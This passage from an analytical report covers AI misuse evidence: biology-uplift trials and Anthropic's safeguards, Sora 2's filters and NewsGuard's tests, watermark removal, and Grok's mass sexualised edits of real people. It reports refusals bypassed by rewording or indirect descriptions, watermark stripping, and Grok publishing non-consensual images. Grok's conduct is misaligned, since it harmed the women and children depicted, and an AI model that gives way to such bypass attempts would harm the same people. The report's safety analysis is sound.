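This makes the trial less reassuring about current models than its headline result suggests. Still, a beginner needs more than better advice in a transcript. Between the second and eighth weeks, volunteers with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Newer tests of models in the laboratory

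No randomised trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to be public. The newer tests mostly measure how the models perform on their own, and the results are mixed.

The closest thing to a test of whether a model can supervise laboratory work by watching it comes from chemistry. *LabRobFail* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can recognise when a laboratory robot has made a mistake. Four general-purpose open-weight models detected failures with an accuracy of between 47% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. They correctly identified when the failure happened less than 14% of the time. These were small models, and they watched a robot arm rather than a student, but a model that can't tell when something went wrong would be a poor supervisor. This difficulty is also consistent with the weakness that video models show with brief events.

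Other tests focus on judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading models the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. They often had the relevant knowledge but showed it only after a one-sentence hint, which a beginner may not know how to give. A company, Gamow Labs, produced the test and ran each model only once per task.

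Ordinary laboratory images are messier than those in exams. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw data, because tests built from the polished images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity researchers face every day. *SciVideoBench* (2025) similarly uses video to test how well models measure, calculate and reason about real experiments.

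Professional scientists seem to face the same limits. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Where Anthropic draws its lines

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons.

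In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had written of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the first threshold, so the company assumes that its leading models do and protects them accordingly. The protections include classifiers that check conversations as they happen, controls on who can obtain an exemption, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

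The VCT plays a modest part in this decision. Anthropic considers a score notable once it matches the experts' 22.1%. Its models now score far above that, so the test can no longer distinguish worrying models from very worrying ones.

For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on people. Biology experts who tried to misuse a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. The model made errors that knowledgeable users caught but less knowledgeable users carried forward, much as the volunteers in the trial did with bad advice. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 only modestly different, with several of the same weaknesses. It nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it already used on its Fable models. These safeguards also restrict some advanced research that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

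Most of this evidence comes from the company that sells the model. In an outside review of the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR calls for third-party evaluations and independent assessments of the risk.

### Acting before anyone has shown uplift

The main reason to act early is that trial results take months to arrive, and by then developers may have released newer models. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. Two of the companies released new flagship models while the volunteers were still at work. A developer that waited for a positive trial before adding safeguards would always be adding them to the previous generation of models. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released the model under stricter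 safeguards.

A trial with 153 people can't rule out a small increase in the chance that an attacker succeeds, and a single success among a very large number of users could do enormous damage.

However, the restrictions immediately hinder people doing legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar work in fields such as virology. Organisations whose research is still affected by the safeguards can apply for verification, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), but a student or a small laboratory may find that harder than a large company.

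Another objection is that nearly any capable model will fail the "we cannot rule it out" standard, so precautions could become permanent without anyone showing that they are needed. The precautions also cover only part of the market. Reflection AI trained its Beam model to refuse harmful requests, and it refuses 88.9% of them across all subjects, but Beam is open-weight, so users can try to remove that training.

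Restricting models early still seems the better choice when a company runs them on its own servers, as long as the restrictions stay narrow. Anthropic could relax its rules within weeks of finding them too broad, but nobody can recall an open-weight model or undo an attack. The restrictions should still come with research into whether they are needed. If about 6.6% of beginners succeed without a model, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

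## Sora 2 and realistic false news footage

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with an iPhone app for sharing its videos. A user typed a short description and got a ten-second clip, usually within five minutes. Unlike most earlier generators, Sora 2 produced matching speech and sound, so it could show a newsreader announcing something that had never happened.

People could always stage false footage with a camera, actors and some editing skill, but Sora 2 let them generate it from a sentence. The app reached a million downloads in five days, and OpenAI closed it on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after its release. OpenAI published figures on how well its safeguards worked, and outsiders began testing the safeguards within weeks.

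### From the prompt to the finished file

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks at several points. Before generating a video, the system ran the user's text and any attached picture through classifiers. If any classifier flagged a violation of OpenAI's rules, the system refused to make the video.

A prompt that looks harmless can still produce a harmful video, so after generation, software also checked frames from the clip, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene. Some classifiers looked for sexual images of children, and a separate model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content rules could block other violations. The transcript was important for false news because a newsreader looks much the same whatever they are saying.

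At launch, OpenAI also did not accept video uploads and restricted photographs of realistic-looking people, which blocked the easiest way to make a deepfake. It later relaxed the restriction on photographs. By March, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could animate photographs of family and friends after declaring that everyone in them had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, but the declaration itself would not stop users who were willing to lie.

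To appear in videos, people could register their face and voice through a feature called cameo, later renamed characters. They chose who could use their likeness, could withdraw permission, and could see every video that included them, even other people's drafts. Sora was supposed to block videos of any other real person, but AP (2026) reported that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after their families' estates and an actors' union protested. These figures included Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's presenter Mister Rogers, who were dead and so could not have registered or refused.

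Finally, OpenAI marked the videos that passed these checks. Downloaded clips carried a visible watermark, a small logo that moved around the picture. Every file also contained provenance data in C2PA, an industry-standard format. The generator writes a statement of origin into the file and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Other software can then check the signature to detect whether anyone has altered the statement. A missing statement proves nothing, though, because many genuine recordings also lack one.

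OpenAI had search tools that could match a clip to Sora's output but kept them for internal use, so a newspaper that received a suspicious video could not run the search itself.

At launch, OpenAI said that all outputs carried a visible watermark. By March 2026, it said that "many outputs" did, although it still promised a watermark on every shared video made from a photograph of a person.

### What the test figures mean

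To test the checks that run after a video is generated, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people trying to get past its safeguards. It ran the prompts through a version of Sora 2 that did not refuse requests, then measured how the checks handled the resulting videos.

The system card reports two measures. The first, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the percentage of unsafe videos that the checks blocked. The second, "not_overrefuse", is the percentage of harmless videos that they let through. A filter that blocked everything would score 100 on the first and zero on the second.

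| Type of content | Unsafe videos blocked (%) | Harmless videos allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70 | 94.60 |
| Sexual content showing a real person's likeness | 98.40 | 97.60 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82 | 99.11 |
| Sexual content showing no real person | 96.04 | 96.20 |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52 | 98.67 |
| Violent or gory scenes | 95.10 | 97.00 |

For sexual content showing no real person, the checks catch about 96% of unsafe videos and allow about 96% of harmless ones. If users made a million requests and 1% of them would produce unsafe sexual content, the checks would miss 3.96% of those 10,000 and let 396 unsafe videos through. They would also block 3.80% of the 990,000 harmless requests, or 37,620 videos, so about four out of five blocked videos would be harmless. Tightening the filter to catch some of the remaining 396 would probably annoy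 thousands more ordinary users.

The 1% is only an assumption, because adversarial test prompts can't show how many real users ask for unsafe videos. They are useful for measuring how well the checks catch attacks that testers have thought of, and for comparing one version with the next. Most real offenders probably try less hard than a professional tester, so the true miss rate is probably lower. The prompt filter would also stop some unsafe requests before they reached the checks in the table, but it would wrongly refuse some harmless ones too. If the harmless test videos came from borderline prompts, as seems likely, the checks would block far less than 3.80% of ordinary requests.

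On the other hand, a user can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 3.96% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 33% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests will fail however often the user repeats them, but a determined user also learns from each refusal.

The table's main limitation here is that it has no row for false news. The nearest category is political persuasion, which may not cover a fake report about an airline or a vaccine. OpenAI concedes in the system card that classifiers have trouble detecting some deceptive content because so much depends on context. The same clip of an official tearing up ballots could be a scene from a political drama or a lie about yesterday's election. OpenAI therefore relied partly on the watermark and provenance data to deal with deception.

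### Twenty false claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested Sora two weeks after its release. Two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims from the company's database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse those (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). They typed in each claim as a plain statement. If Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice.

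Sora turned 16 of the 20 claims into video, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most of the clips looked like news broadcasts. One of the others showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots, and another showed US immigration officers detaining a toddler. Sora made videos of all five claims that had originated in Russian influence operations.

The sample of 20 claims is small. Even if it were a random sample of false news, a success rate of 80% would be compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. It was not random, because the analysts left out six claims about officials, which probably raised the success rate. If they had included those claims and Sora had refused them all, the rate would have been 16 out of 26, or 62%.

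Sora initially refused nine claims but accepted five of them after rewording. The four it still refused were two medical falsehoods, a conspiracy theory about an attack on a British synagogue and a claim that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed protesters. Rubinson and Chomnalez could not tell why Sora blocked these and allowed the others.

The protection for public figures worked better, but not perfectly. On 10 October, Sora rejected a request that named President Zelensky of Ukraine but produced a lookalike from an indirect description. The indirect description failed on several accounts five days later, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem. Similar attempts to depict Donald Trump and Elon Musk failed.

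NewsGuard's test shows that Sora could illustrate false claims, but it does not measure how much harm this added. All 20 claims had already spread online without Sora. NewsGuard considered Sora's toddler clip more realistic than the blurry picture that had accompanied the original claim, which suggests some gain for a propagandist. Estimating Sora's marginal risk would require trying the same prompts on other video generators, which NewsGuard did not do.

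### When the watermark is gone

Sora 2's visible watermark was a weak safeguard. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three free websites that claimed to remove it, and all three succeeded within seconds. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that ordinary handling of a file could also leave a copy without provenance data, the record of its origin.

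Many people now ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested how well this works with 20 Sora videos of false claims, each with and without its visible watermark. They asked xAI's Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated, which gave 40 answers per chatbot with the watermark and 40 without.

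Without the watermark, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 38 of 40 answers, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31. With the watermark, Grok failed 12 times, ChatGPT three times and Gemini never. The chatbots were mostly relying on the watermark. Grok sometimes misread it, and attributed one clip to a nonexistent organisation called "Sora News".

These rates slightly overstate the chatbots' failures, because Chomnalez and Marchl also counted refusals to answer, and a response that the chatbot can't tell does the user no harm. Such responses were rare, occurring in 2.5% of tests for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok. Two of the chatbots even responded that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated. The companies have replaced these models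 since January 2026, and the newer ones may do better.

Purpose-built detectors look for traces of generation in the picture itself. In a test on *FakeParts* (2025), a collection of wholly or partly synthetic videos, 80 ordinary viewers labelled 20 clips each and were right 75.3% of the time, more often than any of the detectors tested.

Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that he had expected people to defeat the watermark quickly. He still thinks companies should use watermarks. They reduce the number of unlabelled fakes because careless users leave them in place, and they can help viewers who come across a clip that has been reposted elsewhere. They offer little protection against a propagandist willing to spend a few minutes removing them.

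### How well people recognise generated video

For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults 18 short videos each in November 2025. Half were real and half were generated by Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. The clips showed everyday scenes related to health, the environment and entertainment, and played without sound. Participants classified 62.5% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They mistook 38.5% of the generated clips for real ones and 36.5% of the real clips for generated ones.

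Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% of the clips right, but their average certainty was 62%. The top quarter got 82% right, with an average certainty of 67%. Some of the gap in scores is due to luck, because even equally skilled people would score differently on a test of only 18 clips. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was just under 14. Skill at spotting fakes may therefore be less of a stable talent than the gap between the groups suggests.

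Overconfident people were also somewhat more willing to share the clips with family or friends. A person one standard deviation more overconfident than average rated their willingness a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale. This held for clips they believed to be real, but more overconfident people were less willing to share clips they believed to be generated. Xue and colleagues point out that these are only correlations. Asking people to judge each video's origin just before the sharing question may also have influenced their answers.

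Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar overall accuracy of 60% among 87 people who each judged 36 silent clips. Participants correctly identified 79% of animated photographs but only 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had made from a written description. The animated photographs came from a different generator, so the gap may reflect the quality of the software more than the method. The study also used only six clips of each kind.

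In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants labelled an average of 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the generated ones as AI, so they labelled less than half of all the clips that way. These averages do not support the study's conclusion that viewers tended to assume videos were synthetic. The conclusion does fit nature footage, where participants recognised real clips as real only 48% of the time.

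People did much better in these experiments than in the study that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which viewers identified only 10.7% of generated videos. The higher scores may overstate how well people spot fakes in everyday viewing, because the researchers asked them to look for fakes, and someone scrolling through a feed may never wonder whether a video is real. The videos also had no sound, which could have made the task easier or harder, since a generated voice might give a fake away or make it more convincing.

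### Changed beliefs and doubt about real footage

Someone can mistake a generated clip for a real one without changing their mind about anything. None of these experiments measured viewers' beliefs about the world before and after watching, so they can't show whether false footage persuades people.

The evidence on persuasion is mostly anecdotal. Rubinson and Chomnalez describe three Sora videos from early October 2025 that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying left-wing protesters. The videos received millions of views, and many users seemed to take them as genuine, even though the watermark was still visible. But comments don't show how many of those users already believed such things were happening. A useful experiment would randomly give people a false claim as video, the same claim as text, or neither, and ask them about it again some weeks later. Comparing the video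 and text groups would show how much more persuasive the video made the claim.

Some people worry more that viewers will doubt real footage than that they will believe fake footage. A politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is AI-generated, and this excuse becomes more plausible as the public sees more convincing fakes. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and a person can benefit from it without making a fake. Journalists can investigate and expose a fake, but the doubt extends to every genuine recording.

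The error rates in Xue and colleagues' experiment give this argument some support. Suppose someone watches 1,000 clips, of which 50 are generated, and makes mistakes at the same rates as the participants. They would believe 19 of the generated clips and dismiss 347 of the 950 real ones. People would presumably be less suspicious when fakes are rare, so 347 is probably much too high. But where most footage is real, even modest suspicion leads to more mistakes about real clips than about fake ones.

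The number of mistakes doesn't show which harm is greater, because some mistakes matter little, such as wrongly doubting a video of a glacier. Doubt does the most damage when a recording is the main evidence against someone powerful, such as footage of a beating in police custody. Even then, witnesses, medical records or a second camera may confirm what happened. The experiments also don't show that people have become more sceptical since video generators appeared, because neither included an earlier measurement.

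Advice that only makes people more suspicious would help them catch more fakes, but they would also reject more genuine recordings. Xue and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling people how well they had done lowered their confidence without improving their accuracy. Signed provenance data from cameras could help more, because it gives viewers a reason to trust a genuine recording.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

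OpenAI published its long description of Sora's safeguards on 23 March 2026 and announced the next day that it would shut Sora down. A spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*) that demand for computing power was growing and that the research team would focus on simulating the physical world to help with robotics.

Sora was also losing users. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and the wider industry was short of processing power. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the app cost about a million dollars a day and that its users had dropped from about a million to 500,000. It also mentioned copyright problems and concern inside the company that low-quality videos could damage OpenAI's brand. Industry sources in Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) said that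 Sora had fallen behind competing models. Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest a billion dollars in OpenAI, but the deal ended before any money changed hands.

None of these accounts gives false news as the main reason for the closure. OpenAI was moving its computing power to more profitable products, so it is not evidence that the company found Sora 2 too dangerous to run.

The Sora app and website shut down on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the API's end date and said OpenAI would permanently delete users' Sora data after a final chance to export it. The notice did not mention the internal search tools, so it is unclear whether OpenAI can still trace an old clip that resurfaces during an election without its marks.

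### Marking and labelling in the European Union

European Union law now requires some of what OpenAI did voluntarily. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a company that supplies a system for generating sound, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. An organisation that uses such a system to make a deepfake must tell the audience that the content is artificial.

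The Act's definition of deepfakes covers convincing imitations of existing objects, places, organisations and events, as well as people, according to the European Commission. A generated clip of a bombed railway station could therefore count even if nobody in it is recognisable. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* says makers of obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work only have to disclose that it contains deepfakes, in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

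Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July gave some suppliers more time. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains, systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, while newer systems had to comply immediately. If OpenAI closed the API on schedule, Sora 2 was withdrawn before the marking duty applied to it.

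Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Content published before the rules took effect does not need a label.

The Act leaves the technical details to a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026. Under the code, companies should generally use more than one layer of marking, such as signed data in the file and a watermark hidden in the picture. They may use a single method if they can show that it works equally well. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* notes that the final version made forensic detection, which looks for traces of generation without relying on a mark, optional because the technology is not yet mature. This is consistent with the poor results of the automated detectors in *FakeParts*. The code also sets a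 deadline of 2 February 2027 for the marking systems to work together.

These duties should make honest use easier to recognise. They will do less to prevent deliberate deception, because a propagandist who strips out the marks is unlikely to add a label. The labelling duty also exempts people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which excludes much of what private individuals post. The marking duty still covers the systems those people use, so it matters more for false footage on social media.

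### The generators that lead now

There is no agreed ranking of video generators. *Why Sora failed*, an analysis by the investment research firm Sacra, identifies ByteDance's Seedance, Google's Veo and Kuaishou's Kling as the leaders even before OpenAI announced Sora's closure. Each company also runs a major video platform, which supplies it with new training data every day. The analysis dates from April 2026 and may be out of date, because the field changes quickly. It also concerns commercial position as much as realism.

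Google's protections are the best documented of the three. The company uses C2PA data and its own hidden watermark, SynthID, which is meant to survive edits such as cropping. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, says that Google has been working with OpenAI, Apple and others to promote trust across platforms. In a very small test, Chomnalez and Marchl removed the visible mark from five images made by Google's own generator, and Gemini still recognised all five. But Google told them that its verification worked only for content from its own systems. The check can therefore show that Google's software made a video of unknown origin, but a negative result does not mean that the video is real.

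By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the EU code that covers marking. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but not ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba, xAI or the video company Runway. These companies may still mark their videos. The law applies to them in the EU whether they sign or not, but if they don't sign, they will have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

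Marking is hardest to enforce on open-weight generators, such as Alibaba's Wan VACE, which Sarfraz and colleagues used for some of their test clips. A user with enough technical skill can remove the marking step from a downloaded copy, which then produces videos without a watermark or provenance data.

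## Grok and sexual images and videos of real people

A fake sexual picture can humiliate the person it shows even if nobody believes it is real, so labels and watermarks that identify it as fake are little help to her. Protecting her depends on stopping people from making or sharing the picture. For about two weeks in the winter of 2025–26, the chatbot Grok made such pictures for its users and shared them. Grok is a product of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X and has since become SpaceXAI.

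### A chatbot that published its own edits

Grok has a public account on X that answers users' questions. The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people. Many users asked Grok to undress or sexualise the person in a photograph. Grok posted the results publicly, where that person and anyone who knew her could see them. OpenAI, by contrast, had launched Sora 2 with a restriction on photographs of realistic-looking people.

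Use of the feature rose sharply after Musk shared altered pictures from Grok on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. These totals include harmless pictures. Users altered photographs of women, including actresses, musicians and people who appeared to be ordinary users of the network.

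### What still worked after the restrictions

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to users who paid for certain features. The number of images fell significantly, but paying users could still use it to undress people in images. About a week later the company announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

This second restriction had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests that the announcement had ruled out but still fulfilled some only slightly milder ones. Grok's separate app and website, where users receive their pictures in private, kept generating sexual content. According to CNA, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

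Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, gave an account more favourable to the company in an October 2026 update. It said the company had also blocked such images on the separate Grok service "at that time", after discussions with the regulator. Both accounts could be true if the block came late or worked badly.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in one sample of Grok's images were still accessible on 15 January, at least a week after Grok had made most of them. Even when X removed a post, the image remained available at its own web address.

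In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including some of an American elected official. Guides to evading the restrictions were also circulating publicly. SpaceX, which was preparing to go public, had estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

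### How 101 images became 23,000

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The centre classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of these, 101 appeared to show children (0.5% of the sample).

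Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. Multiplying by 231 gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

Because the sample is large, the first figure has little sampling error. Its 95% margin is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or about 30,000 images in 3 million. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images, and its 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

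The centre used an AI tool to decide which images were sexualised, and the tool's mistakes could affect the estimate much more than sampling error. If it wrongly flagged one non-sexualised image in five and missed one sexualised image in 20, a true share of 60% would appear as 65%. The estimate would then be about 230,000 images too high, more than seven times the sampling margin. These error rates are invented, but the sampling margin does not account for classification errors of any size.

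False alarms are a bigger problem for rare categories, as with Sora 2's filters. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of the other images as showing sexualised children, it would add about 200 false cases to the sample, twice the number the centre reported. According to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*, the centre had people check the apparent cases, which reduced this problem. But checking flagged images can't recover those the software missed, and reviewers may misjudge the age of a teenager or young adult.

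The centre counted pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing as sexualised, along with more explicit ones. It did not examine the users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs from pictures of invented people, or tell whether someone had consented. Three million is therefore an estimate of the number of images, not victims. Some images may have had no victim, and one woman may appear in many.

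Some later accounts omit these qualifications. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of such material.

### Comparing the counts

The New York Times used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified pictures of women, the other classified them as sexual or not, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

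The research organisation AI Forensics had published an earlier count, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on 5 January. Of the more than 20,000 images in that count, 53% contained people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

The headline figures of 65%, 41% and 53% measure different things. The three counts used different samples but give similar results when only images of women are included. On that basis, the AI Forensics figures give about 43%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed almost two million of its three million images as showing women, which is a little over 40% of all the Grok images in its estimate. All three counts relied on software that judges what a picture shows, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the people shown consented.

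The figures for children are harder to compare. AI Forensics reported that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the centre's 0.5%. But the AI Forensics figure includes 18-year-olds, does not appear to be limited to sexualised pictures, and relies on age estimates from Google's Gemini model.

### Why the social network mattered

Software for undressing people in photographs existed long before Grok. Its users had to find a disreputable site, supply a photograph, often pay, and then distribute the result themselves. On X, the photographs were already there, the tool was free until 8 January, and it published each picture it made.

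Publishing the results also advertised the tool, because each one showed other users what Grok would do. The number of images rose about fourteenfold between the two nine-day periods, then fell after X began charging for the feature. Neither change required a more capable model. The number of people who tried to make fakes probably affected marginal risk far more than any improvement in the fakes' quality.

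For scale, Conger and colleagues cite MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted far more than 43,000 sexualised images of women every day. Comparing the two counts overstates the difference in harm, because the forum held sexual videos while the Grok count includes milder still pictures.

The abuse was also easier to stop because a single company controlled the Grok model, the account that posted the pictures and the network that distributed them. The company could quickly change the rules for every user, and it eventually did so.

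### AI-generated videos of child abuse

The best long-running record of AI-generated sexual abuse material comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK-based hotline that finds such material and works to have it removed. Its analysts identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

They placed 65% of the 2025 videos in Category A, the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that were not AI-generated. The Foundation concludes that offenders are using AI to create more violent material. That is plausible, because offenders using a video generator are not limited to what they can film. But the two groups of videos may come from different kinds of site, which could explain some of the difference.

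The number of videos the Foundation counted rose 265-fold, but the number in existence may have risen by more or less. The Foundation counts what people report to it and what its own analysts find and assess. Its figures could rise because offenders made more videos, because analysts searched in new places, or because someone reported one large collection. The starting figure is also so small that a slight change in it would greatly change the ratio. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024 instead of 13, the increase would have been 132-fold.

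Better detection is still unlikely to explain most of the increase in videos. If the number in circulation had stayed the same, the Foundation would have had to become 265 times better at finding them within a year. Yet its count of all realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, which implies that it identified about 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. Better searching would presumably have raised the count of stills too. It seems more likely that video generators became good enough for offenders to use and many offenders switched from stills.

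The true total may also be much higher than the count. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says that analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they already know the victim in it. They could therefore count a convincing fake of an unfamiliar child as a genuine recording.

Many of these fakes involve real children. Offenders can adapt generators using photographs of past abuse, which victimises the survivors again, or produce material showing a child they know. Some offenders also claim that genuine evidence of their crimes is AI-generated, a form of the liar's dividend. Investigators may then have to prove that a child in a recording exists.

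### Why a provider's checks don't bind open-weight models

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can use layered checks like those on Sora 2, suspend users, and keep records for the police. Stricter rules take effect for everyone as soon as the company introduces them.

None of this applies to an open-weight generator that someone runs on their own computer. The developer's filters usually run separately from the model, so a user who downloads the model can leave them out. The developer can train the model itself to refuse sexual requests, but users can undo this with further training. Releasing a safer version does not protect people from users who keep the old one, and the developer has no account to suspend.

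Developers can best prevent abuse before they release a model, by keeping sexual material and pictures of children out of the training data and testing what the model produces. The Foundation wants the UK to make such testing compulsory, and the government has moved to let designated bodies, including the Foundation, test models for this purpose. Testing only the original model would miss some of the danger, because offenders may use a version that someone has trained further.

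The law can also apply to people who adapt or keep these models. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images. This avoids holding a distant developer responsible for every copy, but the police still have to find the people who have copies.

Small websites also fall outside much of the regulation aimed at large platforms. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They classed 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography.

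Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual imagery of them online at the time, which is about 3% of the women. Another 22 members appeared on pages that paired their biography or portrait with a link to a tool for digitally undressing people. These pages give visitors a named target and a way to make a fake, but they don't prove that anyone has made one.

### The British and European investigations

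Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on internet platforms, covers content that users share with one another, so it applied to the pictures on X. The Act did not generally cover pictures that a chatbot made in a private exchange, so Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service. It did cover such pictures if they were pornographic, in which case the service had to check the user's age.

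A different law made users liable. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one, was already a crime in the UK. On 6 February, creating such an image or asking for one also became a crime.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when the regulator updated the page on 14 October. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had made no finding on the original complaint. It had decided to concentrate on whether X protected people from illegal content. It set aside whether X had protected children from pornography after the company fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

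Ofcom had more success with the separate Grok service, where its powers were weakest. After further discussions, SpaceXAI blocked people with UK internet addresses from using the service's image tools to generate or view pornography.

The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is mainly examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network, and whether it submitted a special risk report before introducing features that could greatly change those risks.

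Vergnolle's findings suggest that X has a weak case on the first question. None of the company's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". But the Commission's case was still undecided when she wrote about it on 3 December.

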